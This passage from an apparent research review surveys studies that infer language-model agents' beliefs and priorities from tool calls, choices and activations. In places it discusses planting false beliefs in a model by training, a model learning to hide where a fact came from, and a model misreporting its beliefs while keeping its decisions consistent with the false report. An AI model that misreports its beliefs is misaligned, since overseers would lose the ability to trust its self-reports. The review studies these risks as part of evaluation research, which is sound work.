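Models may make many unnecessary calls because calling takes almost no effort, much as people look up things they already know when checking is easy. But easy calls should be most attractive when a model knows least, and Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small often skipped the tool in those cases. Calls can also do harm. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on answerable questions and on unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 World Cup.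 Access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 56% to 69%, but it lowered the rate at which models correctly declined to answer the others from 55% to 48%.

Trained habit explains more of the evidence, including call rates that don't vary with what the model knows and small models that ignore a stated price. It is closely related to near-zero cost, since a model that was never penalized for calls in training had little reason to learn when to skip them. But training doesn't produce a uniform habit. When its source was failing, Search-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to search, used its whole search budget on 45% of questions and gave up after one or two searches on another 27%.

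Prompts can change how often a model calls tools without making the calls more informative. Sun and colleagues found that asking models to use tools "only if necessary" made almost no difference. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced calls on easy and hard tasks alike. For one Qwen3 model, each avoided call reduced accuracy about two and a half times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones.

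An operator can override the model's choices by requiring a search before every answer or capping the number of searches, and an observer who sees only the log could mistake either rule for a trait of the model. The evidence suggests that models make unnecessary calls mainly out of habit and because an extra call has little downside, but the balance of these causes must vary between products, and a single log isn't enough to tell them apart.

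### Comparing a model with its own baseline

A tool call is good evidence that a model is uncertain when the designers have made uncertainty the trigger. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems. One of them, the Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent, measures the model's confidence in a direct answer and uses tools only if that confidence falls below a set threshold. The measurement can still be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's confidence that a call is warranted and its confidence in its final answer can err in different directions, so correcting one does not correct the other.

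For other systems, the observer can measure how informative a call is. They can ask the model a set of questions repeatedly without tools and separate those it always gets right from the rest. They can then ask the questions again with the tool available, using the same prompt and software as in the log being studied, and compare how often the model calls the tool for each group. To study doubt rather than ignorance, the observer could sort the questions by how much the model's answers vary, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is probably not in doubt.

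Suppose 30% of new questions are beyond a model's knowledge. With Qwen3-4B's ratio of 1.2 for searches, a call raises the probability that a question is beyond the model's knowledge from 30% to 34%. With Llama-3.1-8B's ratio of 2.1, the probability rises to 47%. GPT-5 mini's ratio on news and well-known facts was about 90, which would raise it to 97%. That ratio rests on only two unnecessary searches in 200, so the true ratio could be as low as 25, which would still put the probability above 90%. The probability would likely be much lower for questions nearer the boundary of what the model knows.

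A baseline applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Qwen3-8B used the calculator on 45% of the problems where it didn't need it but searched on only 18% of the factual questions where it didn't need to, so one rate per model is not enough. The observer should measure the baseline again after any change to the model, prompt or tool, and include pairs of questions that differ only in words such as "latest". To interpret when an agent stops making calls, the observer can run the same task with two different call limits. If the stopping point moves with the limit, it is weak evidence of what the agent has concluded from its results.

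## Testing the inference where the answer is known

An observer can check how well tool calls predict ignorance by repeatedly asking the model the same questions without tools. Beliefs and priorities inferred from behaviour need a similar check, because an inference can fit past choices and still be wrong. Researchers can plant a belief or goal in an agent and see whether an observer can infer it. They can also ask the agent what it believes or look for the belief in its activations.

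### Planted characters

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) had Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, play characters in a text-based dungeon game. Each character combined one of four goals (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine moral outlooks, making 36 profiles. The outlooks came from Dungeons & Dragons, which pairs good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic.

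These outlooks, which the paper calls "belief systems", concern how a character treats other people and rules, not what it thinks is true. In this report's terms, both halves of a profile are closer to priorities, so the study can't show whether an observer can recover an agent's factual beliefs.

The agents explored a grid of 100 rooms, most of which held a moral dilemma or an item to take or leave. On every turn, the agent asked a question about the room and then chose an action. The researchers trained neural networks on thousands of labelled games to predict the profile from the record of rooms, questions and actions. They then tested the networks on 1,559 held-out games.

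The networks identified the goal 98% to 100% of the time, but the best of them identified the moral outlook only 34% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The guesses removed 1.95 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about the goal and 0.52 of the 3.17 bits about the outlook.

The researchers' explanation is that many outlooks lead to the same actions. A character may help a stranger to be kind, to follow the rules or to keep the world in balance. Fewer outlooks lead to cruelty, and the best network recognised chaotic evil characters 59% of the time, compared with 23% for lawful neutral ones. It tended to label ambiguous characters "true neutral", and that label was correct only 23% of the time.

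Some agents may also not have fully adopted their assigned outlooks. The researchers kept only games in which the agent earned at least 70% of the points available for acting in character, but the points were an unreliable measure. In one game, a warden offered a chaotic evil agent power over helpless prisoners. The agent reported the abuse to higher authorities, which the researchers suspect was due to the model's safety training, yet it scored 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with its profile. If an agent never adopts its assigned outlook, a classifier that fails to detect that outlook has not misjudged the agent.

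### What the agents' questions added

Some of the agents' questions seem to reveal their goals. "Can I tell what that scepter is worth from here?" suggests a character who wants wealth, and "Is there anything blocking me from proceeding North?" suggests one in a hurry. Questions about freeing captives or profiting from their captivity could distinguish good characters from evil ones. But asking how to help someone is as ambiguous a sign of a character's goals as actually helping them.

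The accuracy of one of Starace and Soule's weaker classifiers on moral outlooks rose from 19.2% to 23.0% after they filled more of the rooms with moral dilemmas and included the questions in the data. A table in their appendix shows that the extra dilemmas alone raised accuracy to 23.0% and that adding the questions left it unchanged, although Starace and Soule write that the questions probably contributed to the improvement. The classifier already identified goals 99.7% of the time without the questions, so adding them could barely improve that result.

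This is weak evidence about how much real queries reveal. The agents had to ask exactly one question per turn, gave up nothing to ask it, and never received a real answer because the researchers had not switched on the system that would have replied. An observer could therefore learn only from the wording of the questions, not from whether an agent asked, what it was willing to give up for an answer or when it stopped. The agents' actions may already have revealed the same information as the wording.

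### The same classifiers on other models

The researchers then had three other language models play the same 36 profiles, and ran the original classifiers on their games without retraining them.

| Model playing the characters | Outlook identified | Goal identified | Wealth-seekers identified | Safety-seekers identified | Words per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 34.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14 |
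| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 60% | 100% | 6% | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 59% | 98% | 21% | 23 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11.4% | 64% | 100% | 6% | 41 |

For Llama 3.3-70B, the outlook classifier labelled 99% of the games "lawful good". A language-model judge rated the larger model among the best at staying in character, though from only 12 examples per model, so it did not seem to be playing its characters badly. But its questions were nearly three times as long as those in the training data, and the judge could usually tell which of the four models had written a given question. Starace and Soule conclude that the classifiers failed because the new games read so differently from their training games.

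A trained classifier doesn't require a theory of how agents choose. It can pick up habits that no model of rational choice would predict, but it can't separate habits that come from the profile from those that come from the model playing it. It can also fail on a new model without warning, because it always returns one of the labels it was trained on.

Inverting a rational model requires a theory of the agent instead of labelled examples, so an observer can apply it to an agent that nobody has studied before. The observer can then check whether the best candidate set of beliefs and priorities predicts the agent's next choices. The method fails when the theory misdescribes the agent, for example by ignoring a habit of positive testing. Even a correct inference may not show what the agent would do after its environment changes, because behaviour supports only limited predictions.

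### Planted facts

To test the inference of beliefs rather than priorities, a researcher needs an agent that believes a particular statement. One method is to train a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false statement as fact. However, each set of facts requires a new training run.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to accept any statement placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by the fact it assumed. They then gave the model new false facts and counted how often it acted on them without mentioning that they came from the prompt. On simple questions, it did so 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

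They also set tasks that depended on the fact indirectly, such as debugging code or estimating a quantity several steps of reasoning away. On some of these, the model behaved much like one trained separately on that fact alone, but it gave up the fact more readily when a user challenged it.

A further check used a tool that translates a model's activations into words. When the original model read a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often than usual. In the trained model, they appeared no more often than for a true one.

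The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on a fact without citing the prompt. This improved its scores on several tests, but they warn that the training also made those tests harder to trust, because the model might have learned to hide the source of the fact without believing it more deeply.

A planted belief may not have to be this deep for testing inferences from queries, as long as the agent searches as if it were true. In preliminary safety tests, Sutradhar and Roger found that small models often already acted on facts in an ordinary prompt. A researcher could therefore start by telling an agent the odds of each fault in its prompt and checking that its choices follow them.

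Some planted states do not last. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told models to secretly pick one of ten numbers and answer another model's yes/no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had picked. GPT-4o's reply changed on 43% of turns, or 23% when it picked from ten named things instead. In both versions, its reply changed at least once in every game.

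The models had a stable target only when the researchers wrote it into the conversation, probably because a model that never writes down its choice has to work out each answer afresh. Without a written target, there was no secret number for an observer to infer from the model's answers. These models were answering questions rather than asking them, but an agent told to "choose a theory and test it" might similarly shift between theories unless it recorded its choice.

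### Checking stated probabilities against decisions

What an agent says it believes may have little to do with how it acts. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a way to test for this mismatch without knowing the agent's priorities. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease, ask it for a diagnosis in a separate conversation, and then check two conditions.

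The first is that the stated probability should contain everything the agent knows that bears on the decision. If p is the stated probability, a the chosen action and θ the truth about the patient, then

P(θ | p, a) = P(θ | p)

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, then diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 18 of those 40 turn out to have the disease (45%), compared with 12 of the other 60 (20%), the diagnoses used information that the stated probabilities left out.

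This works for any priorities that depend only on the agent's action and on whether the patient is ill. The patient's other details can then affect the decision only by changing the probability of illness. If priorities could vary freely with every detail, they could explain any set of decisions, and there would be nothing to test.

The second condition is that decisions should move in a sensible direction as the stated probability rises. Let d(a) be how much better action a is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, and let P(a | p) be how often the agent takes that action at stated probability p. For some set of values d(a), the average

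Σ P(a | p) × d(a)

must never fall as p rises. The researchers search for values that make this true. They prove that if both conditions hold, the decisions are exactly what some nearly rational agent with those beliefs might have made. "Nearly rational" is a broad category here, which includes agents that follow the softmax rule.

The study tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models could make the diagnosis, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, but the failures were small for the stronger models. Knowing a model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 at both settings and for DeepSeek-R1,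 and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

These failures don't necessarily mean that a model was hiding something. If it rounded the probabilities it gave, or its answers varied slightly, its decisions could still reflect the more precise estimate behind those answers.

Nine combinations clearly passed the second condition, six were borderline, and only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly failed. Passing both conditions would not prove that a stated belief is real, because a capable enough model could misreport its beliefs and keep its decisions consistent with the false report.

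A stated probability that passes the test could still distinguish an agent's beliefs from its priorities. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that doesn't ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be too confident in its diagnosis or reluctant to burden the patient. If its stated probability is a good guide to its decisions, a developer can tell which. But their own test did not include such an agent, since the models received fixed evidence about each patient and could not ask for more.

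Bryan Wilder, a co-author, adds in a newsletter post that it isn't clear whether a belief belongs to the model, to the model with a particular set of instructions, or to the model partway through a particular conversation. In the last case, a probability stated in a fresh conversation may not be the one that guided an agent's search.

### Stated reasons and inferred ones

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) made a similar comparison for priorities. They asked models to choose between two options and to name the attribute that mattered most. In one version, the options were drugs that scored low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. Neither drug was better on everything.

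The researchers used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. They then predicted its choices on 100 new problems from these weights and identified the attribute that contributed most to each predicted choice. Across four models, each with and without extended reasoning, the predictions matched 80% of the choices, but the inferred reason matched the stated one only 61% of the time.

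The 61% is hard to interpret. When the weights predict the wrong choice, the inferred reason supports the other option, so it will almost never match. But each option usually has only one or two advantages, so by a rough calculation, a model that named one of its chosen option's advantages at random would match about half the time. Agreement was better when one attribute clearly dominated. The two reasons for the model's actual choice disagreed 11% of the time in the quarter of cases where the leading attribute was furthest ahead, compared with 42% in the quarter where the top two were closest.

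When the inferred and stated reasons disagreed, the researchers tested which was better by removing one attribute at a time from the problem. In 314 such cases, removing the inferred reason changed the choice 59% of the time, and removing the stated reason changed it 36% of the time. The inferred weights therefore better predicted what would change the model's choice, although the stated reason often mattered too.

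The models saw every attribute of both options, so the study shows only that a model's choices can reveal priorities it describes poorly. If the attributes were hidden until the model requested them, as in the information-board experiments with people, the study could also show whether a model first requests the attributes it weighs most heavily.

### Beliefs decoded during strategic games

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for beliefs in the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. The models played three kinds of game: repeated two-choice games against an opponent with fixed habits, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player has to hide that they do not know a secret word. The researchers trained probes to read hidden facts, such as the opponent's card, from the activations just before the model chose its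 move. They also asked the models about the same facts.

The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five facts tested. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder decoding method.

A more accurate probe may not mean that the model knows more than it reports. In the repeated games, the best estimate of the opponent's habits is roughly the average of its past moves. The researchers could decode those moves individually from the activations, so a probe trained on the right answers might learn to average them even if the model never did.

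They therefore tested whether the decoded beliefs affected the models' choices. They shifted the activations towards a different belief, for example that the opponent held a stronger card, and checked whether the model then played more as it would if that belief were true. In the repeated games it did so in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, the result was close to chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' play much more, but didn't consistently win them more points.

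Part of the problem was a bias toward the first option listed, which was unrelated to belief. In the repeated games, a model often chose the best reply to the opponent's decoded habits with more than 90% probability when that reply was listed first, but the probability was much lower when it was listed second. An observer inferring beliefs from these moves would need to include option order in the forward model.

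The decoded beliefs also became less rational as the games went on. Early changes in belief correlated well with what Bayes' rule predicts, but by the tenth round of the repeated games, the correlation had fallen by more than half. The models were reacting too weakly to new moves. In the chemistry and biology experiments described earlier, models seemed to react too strongly to each batch of results, so an observer can't assume the same correction will work for every task.

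### Using decoded beliefs to explain mistakes

Decoding an agent's beliefs can show whether a bad choice was reasonable given those beliefs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, decoded a rough map from gpt-oss-20b's activations as it moved through mazes. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been correct if the decoded map had been accurate. An observer who knew only the true maze might have concluded that the agent was careless or wanted something other than the goal. Overall, though, more of the agent's moves were correct on the true map (about 87%) than on the decoded one (82.5%).

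Okcu and colleagues studied the same model in a maze with a key and a locked door, and also took the agent's values into account. They inferred from its moves how much it valued each position, then measured how much value each move gave up compared with the best move under its decoded beliefs. This loss fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards. But the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, while guessing among four directions would get 25%. Some of the apparent gap between belief and action may therefore come from poor estimates of the agent's values.

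The method also gives the value of perfect information at each step. The agent could see the whole maze. If parts of the maze were hidden, a researcher could check whether the agent looks around more when this value is high.

Choosing whether to answer a question is closer to a query. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, declined to answer 7% of the time when researchers shifted its activations towards high confidence, and 66.5% of the time when they shifted them towards low confidence. This looks like a much stronger link than the one in the strategic games. However, the researchers defined confidence partly by how little the model favoured declining, so the shift may have acted directly on that preference.

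*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence is strongly linked to whether it then answers or declines. If the same is true of tool use, stated confidence may be a better predictor of whether an agent will search than of whether it needs to.

### What agreement and disagreement mean

When two of these sources disagree, either could be wrong. The table lists the main explanations and a test that can help tell them apart.

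| Sources that disagree | Possible explanations | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Planted and inferred | The inference is wrong, or the agent never took up what the researchers planted | See whether the planted belief or goal affects other tasks |
| Stated and inferred | The agent describes itself badly, or the forward model is wrong | Remove what each account says matters, and see which removal changes the choice |
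| Decoded and inferred | The agent doesn't act on the information, or the probe worked it out for itself | Shift the decoded belief and see whether the choice follows |

Agreement is good evidence only if the two sources could have disagreed. The correlation of 0.76 between stated and inferred beliefs in the chemistry and biology experiments is weak evidence, because the judge that extracted the stated beliefs had also seen the choices. In the medical study, the models gave their probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations, which makes agreement more convincing. Even then, both could reflect the same superficial cue, such as an alarming word in the patient's record.

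Those chemistry and biology experiments are also the only ones mentioned here in which the agents freely chose what to find out. Starace and Soule required a question on every turn, and the other studies supplied the patient's details, the options' attributes, the history of the game or the whole maze. These studies test parts of the inference, but not whether an observer can recover a known belief or priority from a free search.

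The failed server could provide such a test. A researcher could tell an agent the odds of each fault, the time each query takes, and a randomly chosen penalty for missing an intruder, equivalent to losing either one hour or ten. An observer who knew everything except the penalty would try to infer it from the query log. If agents followed the forward model with the choice consistency assumed at the start, the observer could guess the penalty correctly about 92% of the time from the first query alone. A much lower score with a real agent would mean that the agent had ignored its instructions or that the forward model described it badly. Asking the agent to choose a repair without making any queries would help to distinguish these explanations. When the odds of an intruder are modest, only an agent that had taken the higher penalty into account should rebuild the machine.
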